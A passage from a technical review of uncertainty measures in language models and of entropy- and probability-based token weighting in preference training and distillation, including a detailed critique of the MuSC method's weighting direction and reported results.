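If a model represents doubt about a date separately from doubt about a sum, next-token entropy combines whatever part of each reaches the output with uncertainty about wording, so you can't tell from the total which of them changed. Cohen and colleagues' datasets test for right answers, so they provide no evidence of a separate direction for doubt about a constraint. The compliance direction that Heo and colleagues found didn't carry over to new types of instruction, a limitation it shares with most of these probes.

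### What the later stages discard

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where researchers look for uncertainty, in the order the computation reaches them. Individual components first write updates, which add up to the internal state. The unembedding matrix and softmax then turn that state into a token distribution. The last place is the distribution over the meanings of sampled answers. Each stage is derived from the one before it and loses some of its information.

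How much this matters depends on what someone wants to measure. In one example, from a very small Qwen model, the question asks for an opinion. The token distribution is spread over many phrasings, but the answers all take the same side, so comparing their meanings is more informative. In another example, a mathematics question, the sampled answers agree on a wrong result, but the internal state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty, a warning sign that can't be seen from the answers alone.

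Liang and colleagues derive a general rule from this. Write $g$ for the step from an earlier stage to a later one, and $T$ for the property to be measured. If two earlier states $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$g(a) = g(b) \quad\text{but}\quad T(a) \ne T(b)$$

then no score calculated only from the later stage can recover $T$. They don't apply the rule to instruction-following, but it covers the fruit example, in which swapping the probabilities of "apple" and "kiwi" left the entropy unchanged. There $g$ is the step from a token distribution to its entropy, and $T$ is the probability that the answer complies.

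In practice the lost information may be small, so Liang and colleagues measured it for correctness. They trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, starting with features of the sampled answers' meanings and adding features from one earlier stage at a time. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of trivia questions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test:

| Features used | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
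|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus the token distribution | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus the internal state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The internal state added 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.036 on PopQA. For the pretrained version of the model and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it added less than 0.01 on either set. The outputs therefore already contained most of the information these classifiers could use. On the trivia questions, however, the internal state helped most with confident errors, where low entropy is most misleading.

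Liang and colleagues also divided the internal state into directions that have a strong direct effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix and directions that have a weak one. The weak directions should include those that entropy neurons use. They predicted correctness well on their own, but combining them with the strong directions added almost nothing. So most of the information they carry about whether an answer is right is also in the strong directions.

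Liang and colleagues tested average token entropy as a ready-made score, and it did no better than the classifier that used the token distribution, and often did worse. The comparison somewhat favored the classifier, which had learned from labeled answers and also used 20 sampled answers to each question. A similar classifier for instruction fit would need responses labeled for compliance, and avoiding that labeling is much of the reason for using entropy.

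## Training on entropy with and without a constraint: the MuSC experiment

MuSC uses no labels. The chat model writes both the good and the bad answers, and its own entropies determine how much each token counts in training. Huang and colleagues designed MuSC to teach models to handle instructions with many constraints without training data from a stronger model such as GPT-4.

### Producing a worse answer on purpose

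In one setting they drew 2,000 instructions from WizardLM, an existing dataset. In the other, the model invented the instructions itself after seeing ten examples. They discarded any instruction with fewer than three or more than ten constraints and made a preference pair from each of the rest:

1. The model splits the instruction into separate constraints.
2. The researchers remove 30% of the constraints at random, but never the first, which usually defines the task.
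3. The model writes two instructions, one from the full list and one from the shortened list.
4. The model answers both. The answer to the full instruction becomes the chosen response, and the answer to the reduced instruction becomes the rejected one.

In Huang and colleagues' diagram of these steps, the full instruction asks for a four-line poem about a night scene, with five words per line and no reference to the moon or stars. The reduced instruction drops the line count and the ban. The rejected poem has three lines and mentions stars, as intended. But the chosen poem begins "Moonlight glows on still lakes", so it breaks the ban too.

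The model may fail a constraint it was given or meet one it wasn't given, and no step in the procedure would catch either. If the removed constraint was "write in English" and the rest of the instruction is in English, the rejected response will almost certainly be in English anyway. Huang and colleagues write that their method ensures that the rejected response departs from the full instruction, but it only makes this more likely.

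*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) treats constraints that only one of two responses follows as noise. It turns both responses into perfect ones and uses each as the chosen response in its own pair, so the model can learn to follow both a constraint and its opposite. In MuSC, a rejected response that happens to meet a constraint still counts as the worse one.

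### Turning entropies into token weights

Training uses DPO with a weight on every token. Write $x$ for the full instruction, $y^w$ for the chosen response and $y^l$ for the rejected one. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and the fixed copy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t} r^w_t \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})} \;-\; \beta\sum_{t} r^l_t \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t\mid x,y^l_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_t\mid x,y^l_{<t})}\right)$$

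where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one token. If every weight $r_t$ is 1, this is standard DPO.

Each weight is the entropy ratio defined earlier, inverted for tokens in the rejected response. With $H_{\text{full}}$ and $H_{\text{red}}$ for the entropies at a position under the full and the reduced instruction,

$$r^w_t = \min\!\left(2,\ \frac{H_{\text{full}}}{H_{\text{red}}}\right), \qquad r^l_t = \min\!\left(2,\ \frac{H_{\text{red}}}{H_{\text{full}}}\right)$$

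The division is meant to cancel out fluency. For example, a token that completes a word and has an entropy of 0.02 nats under both instructions gets a weight of 1, so it counts as much as it would in standard DPO.

Suppose the entropy at some position is 0.4 nats under the full instruction and 1.2 under the reduced one. In the chosen response the weight is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. In the rejected response it is 1.2/0.4, or 3, which the cap lowers to 2.

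Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss changes by 0.1 times the weight for each unit of change in a token's log-probability. In the example, the loss pushes the chosen token's log-probability up with a strength of 0.033 and the rejected token's down with a strength of 0.2, six times as much. They also add a tenth of the ordinary fine-tuning loss to this loss. Training takes only about 60 updates, with batches of 64 and two passes through at most 2,000 pairs.

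### The weights point the wrong way

According to Huang and colleagues, low entropy under the full instruction and high entropy under the reduced one suggest that a token "aligns well with" the full instruction. They conclude that such a token should have a larger weight in the rejected response and a smaller one in the chosen response. But a larger weight in the rejected response means a heavier penalty, so training most strongly suppresses the rejected tokens that supposedly fit the user's instruction best.

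The problem affects both responses and both directions of the ratio:

| Entropy, full and reduced | What it means, on MuSC's assumption | Response | Weight | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 1.2 | the token fits the full instruction | chosen | 0.33 | raises it weakly |
| 0.4 and 1.2 | the token fits the full instruction | rejected | 2 | lowers it strongly |
| 1.2 and 0.4 | the token fits only the reduced instruction | chosen | 2 | raises it strongly |
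| 1.2 and 0.4 | the token fits only the reduced instruction | rejected | 0.33 | lowers it weakly |

If the second column is right, every row should have the opposite weight. The weights also conflict with the paper's reason for using them, which is that training shouldn't penalize the good tokens in a rejected response or reward the bad tokens in a chosen one.

A misprint is unlikely, because the explanation in words agrees with the formula, and Huang and colleagues kept both unchanged in the version they published at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. The public code repository they link to would show whether the experiments used the ratio as printed or its inverse. If they used the inverse, the results below would be evidence for a different method from the one in the paper.

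The mathematical appendix doesn't show which direction is right either. It derives a form of DPO in which $\beta$ can vary from token to token, as long as $\beta$ depends only on the token and the text before it. The derivation allows token weights in general but gives no reason to prefer one set over another. MuSC's weights don't quite meet the condition, because the same token after the same text gets one weight in a chosen response and the inverse in a rejected one.

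This weighting can lower the probability of a token that both responses begin with. In one of the paper's examples, the chosen response starts with "The group" and the rejected one with "The word". In standard DPO, the two contributions from "The" cancel because they have equal weights and opposite signs. MuSC gives "The" a weight of 0.33 in the chosen response and 2 in the rejected one, so the net weight is −1.67 and training makes "The" less likely.

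*GAW-PO* (2026) is more cautious and never penalizes a rejected token more than standard DPO does. It gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 matches standard DPO, and lowers the weight where penalizing the token is estimated to interfere with preferred behavior. A rejected token that fitted the instruction would plausibly get a low weight under this scheme, whereas MuSC's rationale gives it a high one.

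### Does the ratio mark where a constraint matters?

The formula makes more sense if the ratio describes a position rather than the token at that position. In the paper's other example, the user wants a sentence rewritten in C#, a programming language. The chosen response is a short program, and the rejected one begins "Wow, it's truly hard to believe". Presumably the reduced instruction left out the C# requirement.

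Suppose that under the full instruction the model assigns 96% probability to one opening token for a program and 1% to each of four others, for an entropy of 0.22 nats. Under the reduced instruction it divides its probability evenly among five openings, for an entropy of 1.61 nats. The ratio of the two entropies at the first position is 0.14, so "Wow" gets the maximum weight of 2. That seems right, because the model was nearly certain that another token belonged there. But this reason reverses the paper's rationale, since "Wow" should be penalized for not fitting the full instruction.

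The low weight in the chosen response may also be justified, because the model already gives the right opening a probability of 96% and has little left to learn about it. On this view, where the constraint has made the model certain, MuSC gives less weight to chosen tokens and more to rejected ones.

This account fails when the constraint is a ban. In the earlier request for a fruit without the letter e, the ban raised the entropy from 0.33 to 2.08 nats because it ruled out the obvious answer. If the rejected response contains "apple", that token's weight is 0.33/2.08, or 0.16, so the one token that breaks the constraint gets only 16% of its normal penalty.

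| Constraint | Response | Token | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in C# | chosen | the program's opening | 0.14 |
| Write in C# | rejected | "Wow" | 2 |
| No letter e | chosen | "mango" | 2 |
| No letter e | rejected | "apple" | 0.16 |

A score that marked where a constraint matters would be high in all four rows, but MuSC's is high in only two. When a constraint narrows the choice of tokens, the weight is high for the violating token and low for the compliant one. When a constraint widens the choice, the reverse is true. When a constraint replaces one most likely token with another, as in the French greeting, the entropy may not change, in which case the weight stays at 1.

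The position reading also requires a comparison that isolates the right constraint. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) illustrates why this is difficult with an instruction that asks for three bullet points, at least three uses of the word "barriers" and a postscript that begins with "P.S." Removing only the postscript requirement produced a signal that peaked at the tokens "Post" and "script", where the postscript began. Removing all the constraints produced the strongest signal at the end-of-message marker, and further signals at the first bullet point and several generic words.

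The scores in that paper aren't entropy ratios, and this is a single case, but it suggests that removing several constraints at once can spread the signal over tokens that have little to do with any of them. MuSC falls between the two methods. It removes about one constraint from an instruction with three, so the comparison may isolate that constraint's effect quite well. From an instruction with ten, it removes three, and one ratio reflects the effects of all three.

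### When both entropies are tiny

Near-zero entropies, which are common in Wang and colleagues' mathematical responses, make the weights unstable. When only two tokens are possible and the likelier one has a probability of 99.99%, the entropy is about 0.0010 nats. At 99.95%, it is about 0.0043 nats. The model is practically certain in both cases, but the ratio of the two entropies is 4.2 or 0.24, depending on which is divided by the other. A rise from 1.0 to 1.5 nats reflects a real increase in the number of plausible tokens but gives a ratio of only 1.5.

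The cap limits the damage from high values, but there is no lower limit, so a meaningless difference can still reduce a token's weight to almost zero.

Often this won't matter, because the push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. For a token at 99.95%, that factor is 0.0005, so training can hardly move it whatever its weight. But if the model gives a token a very low probability under the full instruction, the factor is close to 1 and the weight takes full effect. A rejected response can easily contain such tokens because the model wrote it for a different instruction, and some of them will be the violations that training is supposed to correct. Whether such a token counts double or a quarter can then depend on a few hundredths of a percentage point elsewhere in the distribution.

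Adding a small constant to both entropies, which the published formula does not do, would mostly solve this. Adding 0.1 nats lowers the ratio of 4.2 to 1.03, while the worked example with 0.4 and 1.2 nats still gives 0.38 in the chosen response and 2 in the rejected one.

### What the weights added

The best evidence for the weights comes from training the same model on the same pairs with and without them. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using DPO and two related preference-training methods, SimPO and IPO. They tested the results on CFBench and AlpacaEval 2. CFBench's main score is the share of constraints that the model's answers satisfy. AlpacaEval 2 is a general test, and its score is the length-corrected percentage of answers that a judge prefers to a reference model's. Before this training, the model scored 0.64 on CFBench and 21.07 on AlpacaEval 2.

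| Instructions | Method | CFBench, no weights | CFBench, weights | AlpacaEval, no weights | AlpacaEval, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | DPO | 0.68 | 0.70 | 21.49 | 23.87 |
| Self-generated | SimPO | 0.67 | 0.70 | 19.59 | 22.92 |
| Self-generated | IPO | 0.70 | 0.73 | 20.42 | 23.18 |
| Existing | DPO | 0.69 | 0.69 | 20.96 | 23.74 |
| Existing | SimPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 22.02 | 23.28 |
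| Existing | IPO | 0.68 | 0.68 | 22.04 | 24.56 |

The weights raised the AlpacaEval score in all six comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. The six runs are not independent, because they share a starting model, test questions and a judge, but the consistent gain is still evidence that the weights help.

The benefit of the weights was less clear on CFBench, which tests constraints. Preference training without weights already raised the score by 0.03 to 0.06, and the weights added 0.017 on average and nothing in two of the six cases. Their benefit was clearest on general answer quality, where unweighted training did little good or even some harm. If the ratio picked out the tokens that satisfy constraints, the benefit should be clearest on CFBench.

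Tests of other abilities also suggest that the weights may work by limiting side effects. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Llama scored 59.15% before training, 56.71% after unweighted DPO on self-generated instructions and 62.20% with weights. The corresponding scores for Qwen2-7B-Instruct were 75.61%, 71.34% and 75.61%. The largest of these gaps is only nine problems. MMLU scores barely changed. On GSM8K, the weights raised scores with self-generated instructions but slightly lowered them with existing ones.

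Huang and colleagues cite faster training as further support. With the weights, the loss fell and the margin between chosen and rejected responses grew sooner. But a weight of 2 doubles a token's contribution to the margin inside the loss, so some of that speed could come from this scaling alone.

### Entropy against the alternatives

To justify using entropy, Huang and colleagues trained on the existing instructions with other scores as the token weight: the perplexity of the individual token, PMI, KL divergence, and entropy without the division.

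| Token weight | Llama CFBench | Llama AlpacaEval | Qwen2 CFBench | Qwen2 AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.64 | 21.07 | 0.74 | 15.53 |
| Entropy ratio | 0.71 | 23.74 | 0.80 | 20.38 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 22.99 | 0.79 | 19.31 |
| PMI | 0.69 | 21.92 | 0.78 | 17.42 |
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 21.86 | 0.78 | 18.73 |
| Raw entropy | 0.68 | 21.49 | not tested | not tested |

The entropy ratio comes first in every column, but several of the figures don't hold up well.

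The paper gives two sets of CFBench scores for what should be the same Llama model. The AlpacaEval score (23.74) and average answer length (1,631) are the same in the main results and the comparison of weights. But the share of constraints met is 0.69 in the main results and 0.71 in the comparison, and the share of instructions met in full is 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The scores could come from two evaluations of the same model. If the lower scores are right, perplexity beats the entropy ratio on CFBench, with 0.70 and 0.32, and PMI and KL divergence tie with the entropy ratio on the share of constraints met.

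All five published figures in the raw-entropy row match those for DPO without token weights on the self-generated instructions, including the average length of 1,735. Two different training runs are very unlikely to agree that closely. The most likely explanation is that Huang and colleagues put the result without weights in the raw-entropy row. If so, the paper contains no test of raw entropy, and its claim that the division removes the influence of fluency has no experimental support.

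The perplexity row for Qwen2 has the same problem. Its five figures also appear in a separate experiment on ways to create the rejected response, where they are the results for the standard method of dropping constraints. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the entropy ratio's lead over perplexity on Qwen2 is also uncertain.

That separate experiment also includes a third result for nominally the same Llama method, which scored 0.71 on CFBench and 23.43 on AlpacaEval. For Qwen2, the three versions scored 20.29, 20.38 and 19.31 on AlpacaEval. If these are separate runs, repeating the experiment can change the score by about a point, which is as large as the gap between entropy and perplexity.

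Huang and colleagues report no error bars, but we can roughly estimate the uncertainty for AlpacaEval. If each of its 805 prompts is treated as a simple win or loss, a win rate near 24% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Llama scored only 0.75 points higher when trained with the entropy ratio than with perplexity. Because both models answered the same prompts, the uncertainty in the difference may be smaller than for two independent scores, but it would have to be much smaller for a 0.75-point difference to be distinguishable from chance.

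Huang and colleagues describe the differences between DPO, SimPO and IPO as not statistically significant, although on CFBench, with self-generated instructions, IPO led the other two by 0.03 on the share of constraints met. The entropy ratio leads no other token weight by more than 0.03 on that benchmark, so by the same standard the comparison of weights would be inconclusive too.

MuSC attributes the weaker results of perplexity and PMI to their use of only the selected token's probability, on the grounds that this probability is overconfident because a model tends to select likely tokens. That would apply to text scored under the instruction that produced it. But the model didn't select a rejected response's tokens under the full instruction, so when it scores them under that instruction, their low probability could reveal a violation.

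There is another reason to doubt this explanation. If Huang and colleagues divided the two perplexities as they did the entropies, the ratio for a chosen token with probability $P$ under the full instruction and $Q$ under the reduced one is

$$\frac{1/P}{1/Q} = \frac{Q}{P} = e^{-\mathrm{PMI}}$$

Perplexity and PMI would then contain the same information on different scales. Their results differed by 1.07 points on Llama and 1.89 on Qwen2, which suggests that scale or chance can account for gaps of this size. Scale could also explain the weak result for KL divergence, because that measure is close to zero wherever the constraint has no effect and would largely remove those tokens from training. The paper doesn't describe how the alternative scores were scaled.

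### Larger gains from the method as a whole

The evidence that MuSC as a whole improves instruction-following is much stronger than the evidence for its token weights alone. Huang and colleagues compared MuSC with other ways for a model to generate its own training data. In Self-Reward, for example, the model grades several of its own answers. A variant that grades each aspect separately had the highest CFBench score of these other methods on Llama. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for MuSC.

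MuSC raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's CFBench score from 0.74 to 0.78 with self-generated instructions and to 0.79 with existing ones. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 15.53 to 20.08 and 20.29, respectively, and its overall score on ComplexBench, another test of instructions with several constraints, rose from 67.24 to 69.39 and 70.00. The competing methods scored between 0.66 and 0.77 on CFBench and at most 17.17 on AlpacaEval.

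The gains were larger for models that had instruction tuning but no preference training. One such version of Llama-3-8B rose from 0.56 to 0.70 on CFBench. Among Qwen2.5 models, the gains shrank as model size increased, from 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.02 at 32 billion, where the starting score was already 0.87.

How Huang and colleagues made the rejected response affected the scores about as much as how they weighted the tokens, and this effect doesn't depend on what entropy means. Replacing a constraint with its opposite, instead of dropping it, cut Llama's AlpacaEval score from 23.43 to 18.94, and substituting an unrelated constraint cut it to 20.48. Both also lowered the CFBench score from 0.71 to 0.68. Huang and colleagues think these changes moved the instruction too far from the original, so the two responses no longer contrasted usefully.

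GPT-4o assigned all of the instruction-following scores. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would make them more credible. On LLMBar, GPT-4 sometimes mistook polish for compliance. If GPT-4o made the same mistake here, the scores could have risen because the weights improved style rather than compliance. IFEval's automatic checks would have avoided this problem for the constraints they cover.

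### Controls that are missing

The claim that the ratio finds the right tokens rests on two examples, the C# rewrite and the response beginning "The group", in which the paper marks the tokens by weight. There are no token labels to compare the marks with. The C# example is also questionable because the user asked for correct C#, but the chosen program, as printed, lacks a closing quotation mark and wouldn't compile.

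Two simple controls would help explain the gain on AlpacaEval. The first is to shuffle the weights at random among the tokens of each response, which keeps their average and spread but breaks any connection with particular tokens. If shuffled weights worked as well, the gain wouldn't depend on each token's entropy.

An imbalance in the formula could explain this. Extra constraints probably lower the entropy more often than they raise it. If so, chosen tokens tend to get weights below 1 and rejected tokens weights above 1, so training emphasizes suppressing bad responses over promoting good ones. Huang and colleagues cite research that found negative examples especially useful. If the imbalance is the cause, fixed weights, such as 0.8 for every chosen token and 1.2 for every rejected one, might achieve much the same result.

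The second control, inverting the ratio, would directly test the direction of the weighting. If the inverted weights did better, low entropy might be a sign of fit, and the printed formula would be using it backwards. If they did worse, the paper's explanation of why its weights help would be wrong. If the direction made no difference, neither explanation would be needed.

No independent replication of the comparison appears to have been published, and later research on token weights has used other signals. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, criticizes earlier weights based on a token's position or on a separately trained model's probabilities as not robust. Its method, AttentionPO, asks the model to judge which of two responses is better and derives the token weights from the model's attention during the comparison.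 The paper reports better results than existing preference-training methods on AlpacaEval and two other general benchmarks. AttentionPO adds two forward passes per pair, about the same computation MuSC needs to run both responses under the reduced instruction.

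## Other training methods that select or weight tokens by entropy

MuSC compares two versions of an instruction, but most methods that weight training tokens by a model's uncertainty don't. Some concentrate training on tokens where the model is uncertain, others on tokens where the model or its teacher is confident, and both groups report improvements. The two approaches conflict only partly, because the value of a training token depends both on whether it is right and on how much the model still has to learn about it.

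### Skipping what the model already predicts

Fine-tuning raises the probability $p$ of the target token that the training text supplies at each position. As in preference training, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, so the model learns almost nothing from a token it already predicts confidently and correctly.

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon et al., 2025) applies this idea to preference pairs. It averages the token probabilities in each response and trains only on tokens at or below that average. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.08, the average is 0.68, so it trains only on the last two. This rule uses the probability of each token in the response, so it selects by surprisal rather than entropy.

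They chose the rule after finding that less probable tokens produce larger gradients. A model trained on only the more probable tokens learned to separate chosen from rejected responses, but its AlpacaEval 2 score did not improve. Training on only the less probable tokens worked better than training on all tokens.

The main comparison is with SimPO, which resembles DPO but doesn't need a fixed copy of the model. The figures are win rates in percent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are corrected for length. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 problem-solving requests.

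| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, ConfPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, ConfPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 27.1 | 28.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 37.0 | 39.1 | 21.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 27.0 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 32.8 |

ConfPO used between 40% and 49% of the tokens. When Yoon and colleagues selected the same share at random, the two base models scored only 23.3 and 24.0 on AlpacaEval 2, so the choice of tokens matters. MuSC's experiments did not include a random-selection control. Part of ConfPO's lead over SimPO could still come from tuning, because SimPO ran with its published settings and ConfPO with its own.

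ConfPO uses the preference label to decide whether training raises or lowers a token's probability, and uses the token's current probability only to decide whether to include it. It therefore doesn't treat confidence as a sign of quality, but it skips confident errors. In Rana's failed prompts, the forbidden word had an average probability of 0.86. If a rejected response contained such a word and the response's average token probability was below 0.86, ConfPO would leave out the token that most needed correcting.

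### Confident predictions that contradict the target

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (EAFT), argue that correcting confident predictions can do damage. They call a position a "confident conflict" when entropy is low but the target is unlikely. In their example, a model that expects "ball" has to learn "truncated icosahedron". They found many such positions in training text from outside sources but few in text the model wrote itself.

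Their concern is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general abilities while it learns a specialty. In a pilot experiment they ignored tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both entropy and target probability, and this nearly eliminated the forgetting. Their full method keeps every token but multiplies its loss by

$$w_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

where the numerator is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the weight is 0.17/3.00, or about 0.06. If the target is the likely token, this makes little difference because its push was only 0.03 to begin with. If the target is one of the 1% tokens, the push drops from 0.99 to about 0.06.

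Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of these updates. But the gradient on the logits has a length of at most 1.41 in a confident conflict, compared with 0.97 when 20 tokens are equally likely. This difference may grow as the gradient passes back through the network. If it doesn't, the harm probably depends more on what the update overwrites than on its size.

Three models were fine-tuned on 19,000 mathematics solutions from a much larger Qwen model, using either EAFT or ordinary fine-tuning. EAFT scored within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics and lost less on other benchmarks. For example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 69.3 in mathematics with EAFT and 69.4 with ordinary fine-tuning, while its average over three general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point with EAFT and 4.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning.

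When Diao and colleagues discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, regardless of the target's probability, the model scored 65.6 in mathematics, down from 68.3 before fine-tuning. Some of its confident predictions evidently needed correcting.

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* recommends the opposite for these positions. Its method, RankTuner, gives extra weight to an unlikely target when entropy is low, because the model is more likely to be wrong there. At a high-entropy position, an unlikely target may be one of several good wordings.

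RankTuner sorts the tokens from most to least likely and compares the target's rank $R$ with the average rank of a token drawn from the distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_i i\,p_{(i)}, \qquad S = 2^{\,\frac{1}{\log_2(\mathbb{E}[R]+1)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(R+1)}}$$

where $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest probability and $S$ is the weight. In the four-token example the expected rank is 1.06. A target in fourth place gets a weight of 1.44, and one in first place gets 0.97. If the four probabilities are nearly equal, the expected rank is about 2.5 and the fourth token's weight is only 1.09.

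At the confident position, EAFT would give the unlikely target a weight of 0.06 and RankTuner would give it 1.44. In the mathematics experiments, however, RankTuner also multiplies each weight by the target's probability, which reduces 1.44 to 0.014, while the likely token's weight is still 0.94. The software estimates ranks from probability and entropy, so the exact values differ, but the contrast is the same. In these runs, both methods give almost no weight to an unlikely target when the model is confident.

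RankTuner's developers fine-tuned two models on 10,000 mathematics examples. The table shows the models' single-attempt scores, averaged over five benchmarks. TALR, another method, weights tokens mainly by target probability.

| Method | Weight depends on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 15.1 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | nothing | 23.4 | 25.1 |
| EAFT | entropy | 24.0 | 26.2 |
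| TALR | probability | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| RankTuner | both | 37.3 | 40.7 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning seems to come from target probability. Adding entropy made little difference on the first model and may have helped on the second. The ranking of the methods also depends on the experiment. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, TALR scored about five points below EAFT in mathematics on Qwen3-4B and six points below on Qwen2.5-32B.

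### Confident mistakes in distillation

When a model's confident prediction conflicts with the training target, how strongly training should correct it depends on how reliable the target is. In on-policy distillation, a smaller student model writes a response and a larger teacher model provides its next-token distribution at every position. Training then moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's.

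*TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) sorts positions by the student's entropy and by the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions. It estimates that 40% to 47% of tokens have low entropy and low divergence, which means that the student is confident and its predictions are close to the teacher's. Another 3% to 15% have low entropy and high divergence, which means that the student is confidently wrong if the teacher is right.

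They prove that selecting tokens by entropy alone misses such mistakes. Confident agreement and confident disagreement can have the same entropy, so a score that falls to zero along with entropy discards both. As a remedy, Xu and colleagues rescale entropy and divergence to run from 0 to 1, written $\hat h$ and $\hat\delta$, and combine them:

$$s = \hat h + \hat\delta - \hat h\,\hat\delta$$

The score is high if either the entropy or the divergence is high. At an entropy of 0.05, the score is 0.81 when the divergence is 0.8 and 0.07 when the divergence is 0.02.

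They tested this on three pairs of models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Tokens used in training | Qwen3, 8B to 4B | Llama, 70B to 8B | Qwen2.5, 14B to 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.7 | 71.0 | 55.1 |
| Half, by entropy | 78.6 | 74.0 | 54.9 |
| Half, by combined score | 79.1 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| A fifth, by entropy | 74.1 | 73.6 | 54.0 |
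| A fifth, by combined score | 77.6 | 74.2 | 55.8 |
| A tenth, confident mistakes only | 76.1 | 70.4 | 54.1 |

In the last row, a tenth of the tokens was almost as useful as all of them. Low entropy helped to identify that tenth, because on the first pair, the tenth with the highest divergence regardless of entropy gave only 74.3.

The advantage of the combined score over entropy is less certain. Most of the gaps are small, and the two versions also differ in how they select tokens. The entropy version draws tokens at random, favoring those with higher entropy, while the combined version always takes the tokens with the highest scores. A fair comparison would use the same selection procedure for both.

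Disagreement with a teacher isn't proof of an error either. In one of the paper's examples, the student adds 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4. After writing "19", it gives the digit 0 a probability of 91.2%, for a total of 190, while the teacher gives 6 a probability of 60.0%. The sum is 200, so both 190 and 196 are wrong. The student's mistake was writing "19", which no next digit could correct.

### When the teacher is confident

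Low entropy is a more promising sign in a better-informed teacher than in a student, which may be confidently wrong. Ke, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Self-Uncertainty in On-Policy Self-Distillation for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, use the same model as student and teacher but show the teacher a reference solution. The student's final answer determines whether training raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in its response, and the teacher affects only the size of each change.

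Ke and colleagues multiply that change by a weight based on the teacher's entropy $H_t$:

$$\omega_t = \max\!\left(0.1,\ 1-\gamma\,\frac{H_t}{H_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy in the batch and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reduction. The weight has a minimum of 0.1 because earlier researchers found that suppressing uncertain teacher tokens can damage reasoning. In the main experiments with this version, $\gamma$ is 0.3, so the weight never falls below 0.7 and the minimum has no effect.

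Entropy-guided reinforced self-distillation (EGRSD) averaged 67.24% over six mathematics benchmarks on Qwen3-4B, compared with 66.61% for an existing form of self-distillation that treats all tokens equally. On Qwen3-8B, the averages were 68.23% and 67.51%.

In a closer comparison that changes only $\gamma$, Ke and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B at four points during training. Without the entropy weight it scored 67.16, 67.97, 67.64 and 66.81, and with $\gamma$ at 0.3 it scored 66.99, 67.47, 66.53 and 68.23. The entropy weight helped only at the last point, which is the published result, and the averages are 67.4 without it and 67.3 with it. On this evidence, giving a confident teacher more weight makes no clear difference.

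Ke and colleagues designed a second version to keep the useful part of the uncertainty. A "Wait" in a chain of reasoning can have high entropy even if the next few tokens are easy to predict. They call such a position a pivot and replace its entropy with the lowest value in a short window starting there. With a window reaching five tokens ahead and $\gamma$ raised to 1, Qwen3-8B scored 69.32%. The whole gain over the first version came from one 30-problem competition, where the score rose from 45.42% to 52.50%, a difference of about two problems.

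The entropy of Xu and colleagues' Qwen3 teacher had a mean of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.055. They dismiss teacher entropy as uninformative because it is almost constant, but a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that a minority of positions have much higher entropy. Ke and colleagues give such positions less weight. The teachers also differ in that only Ke and colleagues' teacher sees the solution.

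### Reliability of a label and room to learn

The table compares the five rules. At a high-entropy position no token has a very high probability, so a "likely" target there is one that ranks near the top. For TIP, an unlikely target means the teacher disagrees with the student. For EGRSD, the entropy is the teacher's. The table shows RankTuner's weights before it multiplies them by the target probability.

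| Entropy and target | ConfPO | EAFT | RankTuner | TIP, combined score | EGRSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy, likely target | skips it | low weight | about 1 | skips it | almost full weight |
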